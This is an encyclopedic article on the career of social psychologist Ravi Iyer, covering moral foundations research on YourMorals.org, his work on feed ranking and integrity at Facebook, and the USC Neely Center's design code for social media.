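# Ravi Iyer's career: moral psychology, integrity work at Meta and the USC Neely Center

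## Moral psychology, YourMorals.org and Ranker

Ravi Iyer is a social psychologist and data scientist who works on how technology products affect society. He works at the University of Southern California (USC), where he is managing director of the Marshall School of Business' Neely Center for Ethical Leadership and Decision Making. He is also managing director of the Psychology of Technology Institute, a network of behavioral scientists and technologists that the Neely Center runs with Berkeley's Haas School of Business.

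Iyer, an Ohio native, graduated from Columbia University in 1996 with a degree in political science and a minor in computer science, according to Bell's USC alumni profile, *Data King*. He later began a doctorate in psychology at USC, helped start the research website YourMorals.org in 2007 and finished the doctorate in 2011. He also co-founded Ranker, a website of lists that the public votes on. MediaPost's contributor profile *Ravi Iyer*, for an account opened in August 2017, lists him as Ranker's chief data scientist. He then worked at Facebook (now Meta) for more than four years before returning to USC.

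Engagement-based ranking orders the posts in a feed by how likely the user is to click, like, comment on or share them. Content moderation means judging individual posts against rules and removing, labeling or demoting those that break them. Integrity work is the platform industry's name for jobs that reduce harms such as misinformation, harassment and incitement. Iyer did integrity work at Facebook and came away thinking that content moderation was "a band-aid rather than a long-term solution," as he wrote in *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, a guest post for the newsletter of the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. He had started working with Haidt long before, on a different subject.

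### The meeting in Memphis

After Columbia, Iyer worked in Germany, lived for a while in the Philippines and taught English in Korea before he settled in Los Angeles and enrolled at USC to study psychology. He has been a member of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) since 2005, and said in an interview with the society that he first joined to get a discount on its conference.

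Iyer had heard Haidt speak at the Gallup Positive Psychology Summit and wanted to use Haidt's morality scale in his own research, he explained in *Morality and Political Psychology*, a guest post on a Scientific American blog. At SPSP's convention in Memphis, he asked Haidt for a meeting. Haidt "had no idea who I was," Iyer told SPSP, but he agreed and brought a few others along. Iyer said that evening "changed all of our careers."

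Iyer is the source for the story of that evening, but Haidt's account of the timing fits it. After the 2004 presidential election, the Charlottesville Democrats invited Haidt to explain why so many Americans had preferred George Bush to John Kerry, and he found that his new theory of morality explained this well. The following year he, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek began turning the theory into a questionnaire. Haidt writes in *Political Psychology*, a page about his research last updated in 2012, that Iyer offered to put the questionnaire online two years later. Sena Koleva and Peter Ditto, both then at the University of California, Irvine, joined at about the same time.

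Accounts differ on who created YourMorals.org. Haidt names the whole group as creators but adds that Iyer "did nearly all the work," and in his introduction to Iyer's guest post he says that Iyer created the site. Koleva says on her website that the team developed it together, and Bell names Iyer and Graham as co-founders. Most likely, the research program was joint and Iyer did most of the work of building the site. He did not write the questionnaire, which existed before he made his offer.

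### Moral foundations theory and its questionnaire

Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct intuitive concerns, which people weigh differently. Haidt and Craig Joseph, who studied how ideas of virtue vary across cultures, published it in 2004 as an alternative to the view of Lawrence Kohlberg, the founder of modern moral psychology. Kohlberg had argued that morality is fundamentally about justice alone, and that children progress toward it as they learn to take other people's perspectives. Carol Gilligan replied that morality also includes care for others, which does not derive from justice. Richard Shweder, who did his research in India, argued that justice and care mainly describe the morality of secular Western societies. He found that people elsewhere also reason about duty to the group and about purity and sin.

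Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, a review chapter that Iyer co-wrote, use taste as an analogy. The tongue has five kinds of receptor, and every cuisine must please them, however much local history has shaped it. Haidt and Joseph looked for the moral equivalent of those receptors and proposed five:

- care, a dislike of other people's suffering;
- fairness, which grows out of reciprocal exchange and underlies ideas of justice and rights;
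- loyalty to one's own group;
- authority, meaning deference to legitimate leaders and respect for tradition;
- purity, a concern with contamination of the body or the spirit.

Graham and colleagues reduced the theory to four claims and accepted that it would fail if any one of them were false. First, evolution supplies a "first draft" of the moral mind, organized before any experience. Second, culture edits that draft as a child grows up. Third, intuitive reactions come before deliberate reasoning in moral judgment. Fourth, there are many foundations because human groups faced many recurring social problems. They were much less committed to there being exactly five foundations. They expected their list to change within a few years and mentioned liberty as a possible sixth.

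The standard questionnaire has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. Half ask how relevant a consideration is when the person decides whether something is right or wrong, for example whether someone suffered emotionally (care). The other half ask for agreement with a statement, such as "I am proud of my country's history" (loyalty). Each answer earns 0 to 5 points, so a foundation's total runs from 0 to 30. Two more unscored questions check whether people are paying attention. The questionnaire originally had 40 questions. Haidt writes on the website of his book The Righteous Mind that 20 is the fewest he and his colleagues would endorse.

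Suppose a volunteer answers the six care questions with 5, 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3, and the six purity questions with 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 and 0. Her scores are the totals, 23 for care and 6 for purity. The self-scoring *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) lists the averages for a politically moderate American as 20.2 for care and 12.6 for purity. She is a little above average on care and far below average on purity, which is the usual pattern for a liberal. Researchers often divide each total by six and report a mean between 0 and 5, here 3.83 for care and 1.00 for purity. Both versions measure what she says matters to her, which may differ from how she would behave.

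Visitors to YourMorals.org registered, gave basic demographic details and a political label, and then chose among 30 to 40 studies, each with a title and a one-sentence description. At the end of each scale, the site calculated the visitor's score and graphed it beside other people's. Iyer regarded that comparison as the innovation because it gave people a reason to take part without payment. Koleva counts more than half a million registered participants, gathered with no marketing budget.

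### Two studies from the site

"Mapping the Moral Domain" (2011) presented the questionnaire to other researchers. Graham led the paper, with Nosek, Haidt, Iyer, Koleva and Ditto as co-authors. The team surveyed 35,000 people who called themselves liberal or conservative, according to a USC news story with the same title (North-Hager, 2011).

The team first checked whether people's answers fall into five groups. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for sets of questions people tend to answer alike. According to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), a five-factor model fitted the answers better than a two-factor or one-factor model. The team also compared the scores with other measures. People with high care scores tended to be more empathetic and more pacifist. High purity scores were associated with religious attendance, sensitivity to disgust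 and disapproval of casual sex, and high authority scores with respect for tradition.

The political result made the theory well known. Liberals in the study centered morality on protecting individuals from harm and unfair treatment, while conservatives gave more weight to family, tradition and the sacred. In North-Hager's report, Graham gave the example that a liberal is more likely to treat equal pay as a moral issue, and a conservative more likely to call it immoral for a soldier to disagree with a commanding officer. Differences between world regions were small by comparison. Participants from South, East and Southeast Asia scored higher on loyalty and purity than Western participants and only very slightly higher on the rest, but all of them had found an English-language academic website and answered in English, so they may not have been typical of their regions.

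Iyer was the lead author of the second study, *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012). Libertarian participants had complained that the questionnaire left out the value they cared about most. In response, Iyer and his colleagues wrote 11 questions about liberty in the style of the original form. In answers from 3,732 people, six questions about economic freedom and government formed one group, and three about freedom of lifestyle formed another.

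The full study covered 157,804 visitors who had grown up in the United States and used the site between June 2007 and January 2011. Of these, 11,994 chose "libertarian" as their political label, an option that most large surveys do not offer. The team compared libertarians with liberals and conservatives on 16 measures, though each visitor completed only some of them. The mean scores on the moral questions, on a scale from 0 to 5, were as follows.

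| Concern | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| Fairness | 3.09 | 3.76 | 3.02 |
| Loyalty | 2.25 | 2.14 | 3.12 |
| Authority | 2.16 | 2.12 | 3.32 |
| Purity | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.00 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 |
| Economic liberty | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 |

Like liberals, libertarians scored low on loyalty, authority and purity. They scored close to conservatives on fairness and below both groups on care. They scored highest on both kinds of liberty, exceeding liberals on economic liberty by about two and a half standard deviations. As a check, the team used a computer to sort 3,094 people into three clusters by their moral scores alone. In the cluster with the highest liberty scores and the lowest scores on everything else, 60% called themselves libertarian.

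Libertarians also reported less empathic concern (3.21) than liberals (3.92) or conservatives (3.57), and identified less with people around the world than liberals did. They did better than both groups on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some of these differences reflect sex rather than ideology, since 80% of the libertarians were men, compared with 51% of the liberals. When Iyer and colleagues compared men with men and women with women, the libertarians' advantage over liberals on the puzzles shrank by about half, and among women it was no longer statistically significant. The gaps in empathy and in the moral scores hardly changed.

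### Volunteers and factors

Both studies rely on people who sought out a morality quiz. Among the American visitors in the libertarian study, 61.5% called themselves liberal and 13.5% conservative, a very different mix from the country as a whole. Iyer and colleagues therefore only compared groups and did not estimate what share of libertarians hold any belief. Even these comparisons can mislead if the conservatives who visit such a site differ from other conservatives.

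While still a graduate student, Iyer had devised a partial check. Web servers record which page a visitor came from, so he could test whether the liberal-conservative pattern appeared separately among people who arrived from the New York Times, the Houston Chronicle, conservative blogs, libertarian magazines and a search for "morality quiz." It appeared in each group, and he concluded only that the pattern was robust among the kind of people who read about news or politics online. Atari and colleagues report that other researchers have since replicated the political difference several times, which is stronger support than any check within the site could give.

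The evidence for the five-factor structure is weaker. It fitted the data better than rival models in 2011, but in that study and in later replications the fit was well below the level that statisticians conventionally require. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the existing models on new samples, found that none fitted adequately and built one with seven foundations. Care and fairness remained single foundations, but loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and purity also split in two. The five-factor model fitted even less well when the questionnaire was translated. In Iran, for instance, the answers did not follow the five-factor pattern, so a comparison of Iranian and American scores means little.

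However, in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures*, Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) found support for at least five separate moral concerns in data from 30 societies, although individual questions behaved differently inside and outside the "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Some of the misfit may also come from the questionnaire rather than the theory. In *Measuring Morality*, which used data from 464,229 people, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) got a much better fit once their model accounted for the two types of question, relevance and agreement.

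Haidt, Graham and Koleva answered these objections in 2023, in the revision led by Mohammad Atari, which Iyer did not co-author. The team dropped the relevance questions, wrote 116 new statements and cut them in stages to 36, testing them in local languages and in samples from 25 populations. Several of those samples matched national demographics, so the new questionnaire no longer relied on visitors to one website. The revision also split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution), because many people value one without the other. Atari and colleagues report that the new questionnaire is reliable across cultures and predicts related attitudes better than the old one.

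The split also changes how to read the libertarian study. A libertarian who believes strongly in reward for effort and cares little for equal outcomes could score low on the old fairness scale, so a mean of 3.09 may reflect indifference to equality more than to fairness. Iyer anticipated this problem in his Scientific American post, where he wrote that the group was working on proportionality and that liberty was "certain" to join the next version of the theory. The 2023 questionnaire includes proportionality but has no liberty scale. Researchers who want one can still add the questions from 2012. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* used all nine.

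### Ranker and Civil Politics

Iyer combined this research with a job in industry. He helped co-found Ranker and build its initial algorithms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's biographical note *Ravi Iyer*. The site publishes lists on almost any subject, from television shows to life goals, and visitors vote to rank the items on each list. TCA Venture Group's investor page *Ranker* (2016) reports more than 10 million votes and 40 million visitors a month.

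As chief data scientist, Iyer had to make sure that Ranker's lists accurately represented the crowd's opinion. He also searched the votes for connections between tastes, so that a marketer could learn which shows and snacks appealed to people with particular life goals. He knew the method from USC and described it to Bell as studying opinions and behavior online and "factor analyzing that into personality traits." He believed firmly in the wisdom of crowds, the idea that the combined judgment of many ordinary people can be better than an expert's. His example was a World Cup in which Ranker's voters made better predictions than the statistician Nate Silver, though one tournament is weak evidence. A vote on Ranker at least expresses a deliberate opinion about the thing ranked, while a click in an engagement-ranked feed may not.

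While working at Ranker, Iyer was executive director of Civil Politics, a nonprofit that tried to use moral psychology to reduce political hostility by connecting researchers with people who work on such conflicts. He told SPSP that politics had become the worst of the current divisions, because disliking conservatives or liberals is far more socially acceptable than disliking people of another race. The group hoped that people who understand the other side's moral concerns would be slower to treat its members as villains, though in his Scientific American post Iyer said only that this would "perhaps" happen.

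He was more certain that psychology had helped him as a data scientist. He argued that much of technology companies' data records what people think and do, and that its biases are often psychological. Even a credit score looked to him a lot like a personality variable. Psychologists also learn to handle every stage of a study, from collecting and cleaning data to presenting the results, and he advised students to offer those skills to employers outside universities. He told Bell that knowing how to measure values was especially useful because the best technology companies were trying to work out how to give people "more meaningful experiences, as opposed to just giving people more stuff."

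## Integrity and ranking work at Facebook

Iyer, who had trained in psychology, worked at Meta for "about four and a half years," he told Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He had left by January 2023, when the Wall Street Journal quoted him as a former data science manager, so he probably joined by the middle of 2018. He was also a research manager and a product manager there, according to *Ethically Designing Social Media*, the David Eccles School of Business' account of a talk he gave at the University of Utah.

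Iyer started out working on polarization, he said on a podcast (DiResta, Iyer and colleagues, 2025, *A World Without Caesars*). Haidt writes in his introduction to Iyer's guest post that Iyer spent part of his time on the civic integrity team. His work covered Myanmar and India, among other places, and he collaborated on dozens of internal studies of reshares and other parts of feed ranking, according to Iyer and Schroeder (2023, *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*). Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked many of those studies in 2021. Iyer writes only that he was "a part of" the efforts to change the ranking. Executives decided which changes to launch and turned down some of the integrity teams' proposals.

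### How the feed scores a post

A Facebook user's friends, groups and pages produce more posts than she will ever read, so the feed has to put them in order. For each post, machine-learning models estimate how likely she is to like it, comment on it, reshare it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

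This is a simplification. The real system is "incredibly complex, with many layers," according to Lada, Wang and Yan in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021). But the company chooses the weights, and changing them can reverse the order of two posts.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15 (all numbers here are invented). Post A is a friend's vacation photo, with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. Post B is an attack on a politician, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. Post A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25 and Post B scores 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.49, so the attack ranks first. If the company drops the comment term, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.04, so the photo ranks first without anyone having to judge what either post says.

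In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, describes the point system that staff used to measure success. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. A multiplier then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that emoji reactions, including the angry face, had already counted five times as much as a like since 2017.

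Zuckerberg's public reason for the change was research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with others. The company also had a business reason, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The change worked by that standard. In tests from August 2018, comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved, although people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Posts from close friends were also more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

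### Publishers and parties adapt

That fall Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts spread the most. He cited a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying," which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had trouble getting its self-care articles and animal stories noticed. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

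Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

The people complaining had a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties had reason to blame the algorithm for their own attacks. But the complaints came from several countries and were consistent with Facebook's own data. The company's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares." Lars Backstrom, then a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any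 optimization and that the integrity team existed to limit this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook. Both men could be right even if the 2018 weights made political posts nastier.

Iyer often tells the Peretti story. He told Hendrix that publishers' complaints about having to publish things they were not proud of "inspired a lot of this work."

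### The ranking changes

The integrity teams' proposals focused on reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares," posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Later the teams looked at "downstream MSI," a bonus for posts that the system predicted would get comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Facebook removed that bonus for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that this reduced false content.

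Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of content. According to her memo, he was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

The following month, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that the company had largely shelved its research on polarization. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, answered that the Journal had picked a few rejected projects and ignored dozens of changes that the research had informed. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Rosen listed reduced clickbait, limits on which groups Facebook recommended and a fact-checking program with more than 60 partners. He also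 listed the 2018 change, because it favored friends and family over news. Facebook's data scientists had already found that the change amplified angry voices by giving heavy weight to reshares.

Meta next changed how it ranked political content. Stepanov and Gupta record the first tests in February 2021 in *Political Content in Feeds*, a log that Meta kept from 2021 to 2025. That August, the company began putting less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give it negative feedback. It applied the lower weights worldwide in July 2022. The Journal later reported that "less emphasis" understated the change, because the tests had removed predicted comments and shares from the score for political posts altogether.

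Iyer lists this among the efforts he was part of, along with removing the incentive for anger reactions and weakening the incentive to seek reshares on all content. He also lists adding surveys and buttons that let users report content they had engaged with but disliked, or had liked without engaging with it. The surveys matter to ranking because a model can learn to predict the answers, and the ranking score can then include those predictions as another term.

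*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, an essay Iyer co-wrote in 2023, collects much of the published evidence on the effects of such changes.

| Change | Reported effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts | About half as many anger reactions to them; less bullying, misinformation and graphic content; 0.18% fewer visits | Internal documents, via the Wall Street Journal |
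| Less engagement-based ranking of health posts | 12% less misinformation, 7% fewer negative interactions | Internal documents, via the Associated Press |
| Less weight on anger reactions | Less misinformation and graphic content | Leaked launch note, 2020 |
| Less weight on predicted reshares in at-risk countries | Less inflammatory content | Leaked experiment, 2021 |
| Less weight on comments and shares for all posts | No figure | Iyer's account |
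| New surveys and feedback buttons | No figure | Iyer's account; Meta also reports using surveys |

Most of the measured effects therefore rest on company documents, but the account of Iyer's own part in the work relies on his word. The leaked documents cover only a small selection of the many experiments Facebook ran, and those may not be typical.

Part of the fall in anger reactions came from people seeing less civic content. The essay puts the fall at more than 50%, while 何蕙安, a journalist who summarized the Journal's report in Chinese for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, puts it at "nearly half." She also reports that views of civic content fell by almost a third. If views fell by a third and anger reactions by half, anger reactions per view fell by about a quarter.

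The Cato Institute objected to the whole argument about anger. Giving reactions extra weight made some sense, because they are rarer than likes and so a stronger sign of interest. People also used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry," which is good evidence that anger did not dominate the entire feed. But some posts may still have risen mainly because they made people angry, and the leaked 2020 test suggests that discounting the angry reaction removed some harmful posts. Facebook eventually cut the reaction's weight to zero.

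### Lost reach

The Wall Street Journal reported that in late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, went further than the integrity teams' gradual adjustments. They chose the most drastic option presented to them and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of content from publishers that Facebook rated as high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, then fell more than views of content from outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell.

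The rise in complaints may be consistent with the reported drop in misinformation, because complaints depend on what users choose to report, while the internal measures were meant to track what was on the platform. Users said their feeds were more worth their time, but about 60% of American users thought Facebook was bad for politics both before and after the test. An internal review concluded that demoting civic content across the board achieved some of the company's aims, but inefficiently and with major drawbacks. Zuckerberg stopped the plan in mid-2022.

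Meta kept a milder version. Political content fell from about 6% of what users saw around the 2020 election to below 3% by late 2022, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Social Media Today. Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said users wanted less politics but still wanted to be able to engage with it, and that the company was trying to deliver this.

Publishers lost reach when Facebook's ranking changes limited the spread of political and health content. Courier Newsroom posted 14.5% more in October 2022 but reached 42.5% fewer people, and Mother Jones lost 35% of its reach that year. Some outlets turned to sensational crime stories instead, 何蕙安 notes.

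Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, measured the longer decline from outside the company. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations from January 2016 to February 2025, which had drawn 7.9 billion reactions, and compared them with posts by 21 non-news pages such as Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by 78% on average, while reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78%. News organizations had not cut back on posting and Facebook had not lost users, so Meta's ranking is by far the most likely cause.

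The comparison can't isolate the effect of the changes Iyer worked on. Talaga and colleagues list 399 policy announcements over the whole period, and part of the decline came after he had left. Reactions are also an imperfect measure of visibility, since a feed that no longer favors provocative posts may get fewer reactions per view. Low-quality sources lost the most in their data, the opposite of what Facebook found in its internal test. The two results cover different periods and use different ratings of quality, so both may be right.

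In January 2025 Meta ended its policy of playing down civic content, and reactions to news recovered, especially to low-quality news. Meta had not made clear which ranking changes it would undo, and Iyer (2025), in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, worried that it might also restore the old rewards for comments and reshares. He pointed out that Facebook had used similar limits on reshared posts to protect people in Ethiopia, and that a change meant to calm an American argument about free speech could lead to incitement elsewhere.

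### The 2020 election experiments

It is harder to establish whether any of this affects how people feel about their opponents. During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran product experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. The first four papers appeared in July 2023.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some users a feed in reverse chronological order. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Another experiment removed reshared posts from the Facebook feed. Users saw less political content from untrustworthy sources and clicked on partisan news less, but also knew less about the news. A further experiment cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. None of the three experiments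 produced a statistically significant change in polarization.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, took this as support for the company. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), he wrote that there was "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization, and that the results challenged the common belief that resharing drives it. The academics' own summary, the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), had a different emphasis, stating that algorithms were "extremely influential" in what people saw but that changing them did not sway attitudes.

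Iyer and Schroeder accepted the results but disputed Clegg's reading of them. They argued that political attitudes are stable and that changing one source of information for three months, while everything else stays the same, will rarely change them. An internal Facebook study with a larger sample had also found that large ranking changes had no effect on well-being, and the researchers recommended asking people about specific experiences instead. More importantly, the experiments changed individual feeds, for example by removing reshares, while publishers, politicians and users' friends kept responding to the incentives of the ordinary algorithm.

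This is a fair point about the design of the experiments, and it applies to the Polish party as much as to BuzzFeed. It also means that no one has directly tested the larger claim that ranking polarizes a society over years. Iyer and Schroeder concede that nobody can randomly assign whole communities to use a platform or go without it for years. They rely on publishers' reports, experiments about what spreads, and laboratory studies in which divisive material worsens attitudes toward other groups.

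In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, researchers used a browser extension to rerank people's feeds on X. The new order shifted political attitudes by as much as they change over several years in long-term US surveys (Becker, 2025, *Algorithms Shift Polarization*). Changes to individual feeds can therefore move attitudes, which weakens Iyer and Schroeder's explanation of the 2020 results but strengthens their view that ranking matters.

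William Brady and his colleagues studied Bluesky during the eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University (2026), they found that engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and made it harder for users to judge social norms. A chronological feed did better on Bluesky than on Facebook, showing users less contentious content while they still enjoyed the platform. Iyer and Schroeder had suggested that results might differ because Facebook's chronological feed mixed friends' posts with everything from groups, pages and hyperactive accounts. They expected a feed of only friends' original posts to perform very differently.

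### Why he called moderation a "band-aid"

Iyer's view of moderation was partly shaped by countries that Facebook's staff knew poorly. He told DiResta and colleagues that it is hard for anyone to decide what people in Myanmar or Ethiopia should be allowed to say, and harder for a company thousands of miles away. In his experience, hate speech rules led moderators to take down remarks like "men are scum" and leave up "fear speech," which warns of a danger without attacking anyone. In India, for example, rumors about child abductions had led mobs to lynch people. A rule against fear speech would also catch ordinary crime reporting, so he did not think a better policy could solve the problem.

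He preferred the "break the glass" measures he had worked on, which were temporary design changes for a crisis. Some removed rewards for comments or reshares. Others limited how much one account could do. Around the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, for example, Facebook reduced the number of group invitations a person could send. In India it introduced a "profile lock" to protect users from strangers. At Utah he called such adjustments "3% solutions" because each one makes only a small difference.

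Rosen had described moderation more favorably in 2020, writing that almost 90% of the hate speech Facebook removed had been detected by its systems before anyone reported it. But that figure doesn't measure how much hate speech the company missed, and it leaves out divisive posts that break no rule. Iyer considers moderation essential for a limited set of harms, but argues that it can't reach the scale of the platform without too many mistakes and too much bias. He cites an estimate of only 302 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020.

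Iyer is modest about what the design changes achieved. "I know we didn't fix the problem," he wrote in his guest post, and he told Hendrix that engagement still dominates ranking. He was running the Psychology of Technology Institute at USC by March 2023, when Jurecic, Rozenshtein and colleagues interviewed him for the Lawfare podcast (*Ravi Iyer on How to Improve Technology Through Design*).

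## First years at the Neely Center: ranking research, surveys and a design code

As Iyer was leaving Meta, a professor he had once worked with became director of USC's Neely Center and "brought me on board," he told Hendrix (2023) in *A Design Code for Big Tech*. The director is Nathanael Fast, who studies management and founded the Psychology of Technology Institute with Juliana Schroeder of Berkeley. The center works on the ethics of technology, including AI, virtual reality and social media. The institute held its sixth annual conference in November 2022. Iyer first appears in its activity log, *Advancing technological intelligence to improve the human-technology relationship*, in the entry for January 5, 2023, which lists him as managing director.

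Sources differ on his title at the center. USC called him its managing director when it announced the design code in the fall of 2023, but Techdirt's *Could A Design Code Help Social Media Serve Society Better?* (2024) introduced him as its research director, and his USC profile has used both titles at once. Research director was probably his earlier title, repeated from an old biography. He co-writes research, speaks publicly for the center and takes its proposals to companies and governments.

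### The reply to Haidt and Schmidt

In May 2023, Haidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in The Atlantic that AI would make social media much more toxic. They expected AI to flood public debate with garbage, give a personalized "super-influencer" to anyone who could pay, keep children online for longer and strengthen authoritarian governments. Haidt had consulted Iyer but did not use all of his suggestions. Haidt regretted this and published them as a guest post in June. Iyer agreed with them about the four threats but wanted to change four of their five proposed reforms.

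Haidt and Schmidt wanted platforms to authenticate every user. Iyer replied that accountability does not require identification. He argued that eBay sellers behave well mainly because a good rating is worth money to them, and that many people do harmful things online under their own names. A platform could make new accounts earn trust before it shows their posts widely, and could reduce the reach of people whose comments other users keep voting down. In one leaked Facebook document, a small set of users accounted for nearly half of all uncivil comments. Relying on reputation instead of identification would also protect people who need anonymity under authoritarian governments.

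One reader objected below the post that malicious users could gang up on someone and vote them down. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which Iyer co-wrote, platforms have had the same problem with reports and blocks. Some limit how much these signals count, and some have tried scoring how far they can trust each user. A reputation system therefore needs protection from this kind of abuse, as does any system that relies on users' votes.

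The second reform was to mark AI-generated images and sound. Iyer thought that bad actors would not label their fakes and that detection would get harder as AI improved, so he preferred to mark trustworthy content. Cameras and editing programs would record an image's origin and any edits, and platforms would favor images with such a record. Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others were already building such systems. But a record of origin can't show that a caption is true, so a genuine photograph of one war can still mislead people if it is captioned as another.

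Haidt and Schmidt also asked for more data transparency. Iyer wanted to concentrate on product experiments, because only comparing randomly chosen groups shows what a design change causes. He added that when an AI system's own designers don't fully understand it, outsiders learn much less from its code than from the effect of changing it. That July, he and Nathaniel Lubin proposed in Lawfare that companies show approved outside reviewers their experiments and the decisions that followed, and publish them on a regulated timetable.

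The fourth reform would make platforms liable for some of their choices. Iyer compared platforms to builders, an analogy he credits to colleagues at the Center for Humane Technology. A builder is responsible for using flammable materials, though not for every bad thing that happens in a building. Likewise, a platform should answer for a design that encourages harmful posts, but not for every harmful post. He told Hendrix that ranking children's feeds by engagement was like using cheap materials to undercut competitors. Common minimum standards would let companies compete in some other way.

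The analogy explains well why a company might want its rivals to face the same rules, but it is less useful for deciding what those rules should be. A laboratory can test whether cladding burns, and everyone agrees that fire is bad, but Iyer told Hendrix that there was no established best practice for measuring what users think is good quality.

He suggested no changes to the last reform, which was to raise the age of "internet adulthood" from 13 to 16 and enforce it. He thought this would restore parents' role as gatekeepers. Teenagers aged 13 to 15 could still open an account with a parent's consent, or watch educational videos without an account.

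### The design code

The Neely Center published its Design Code for Social Media in the fall of 2023, and Iyer presented it that September. According to USC Marshall's *Neely Center Continues Its Leading Ethical Voice*, the center drew up nine recommendations from companies' internal work and outside studies, with help from technologists, academics and civil society groups. Many came from the emergency measures Iyer had worked on at Meta. His interview with Hendrix and the center's own announcement cover the main requirements and the reasons for them:

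- Rank posts by quality instead of engagement, especially in important conversations. This removes publishers' incentive to be sensational.
- Let users say what they do and don't want to see, and respect the answer even when their clicks contradict it. People engage with plenty of things they don't want.
- Limit how much any one account can do, so that a small group can't dominate a discussion or harass someone en masse.
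- Set accounts to private by default, above all for minors.
- Let parents mark a phone as a child's phone, and have apps on that phone apply protections for children. Apps then learn nothing else about the child, and adults don't have to show identification.
- Keep features such as infinite scroll and autoplay away from children, who lose sleep when a product tries to maximize their time on it.
- Publish the results of product experiments, so that the next design code has better evidence behind it.

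The proposal on phones is more cautious than Iyer's position in June. It sets no age, because the parent decides when to buy the child an adult phone. Iyer called it "low hanging fruit" because free-speech groups were more comfortable with it than with a ban below a certain age, and because it avoided the errors platforms make when they estimate ages. He later helped write part of a chapter of Haidt's book The Anxious Generation (2024), which includes the same idea.

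Iyer wanted the code to be specific because a company can claim to follow a vague principle without changing much. *Preventing Unwanted Experiences*, the Minnesota House of Representatives' slides for a 2024 bill that drew on the code, shows how specific a rule can be. By default, only friends and friends of friends could start a conversation with a user. New accounts could not comment, message, invite or send friend requests more than the median user does. Established accounts would lose influence as their activity went more than two standard deviations beyond the median.

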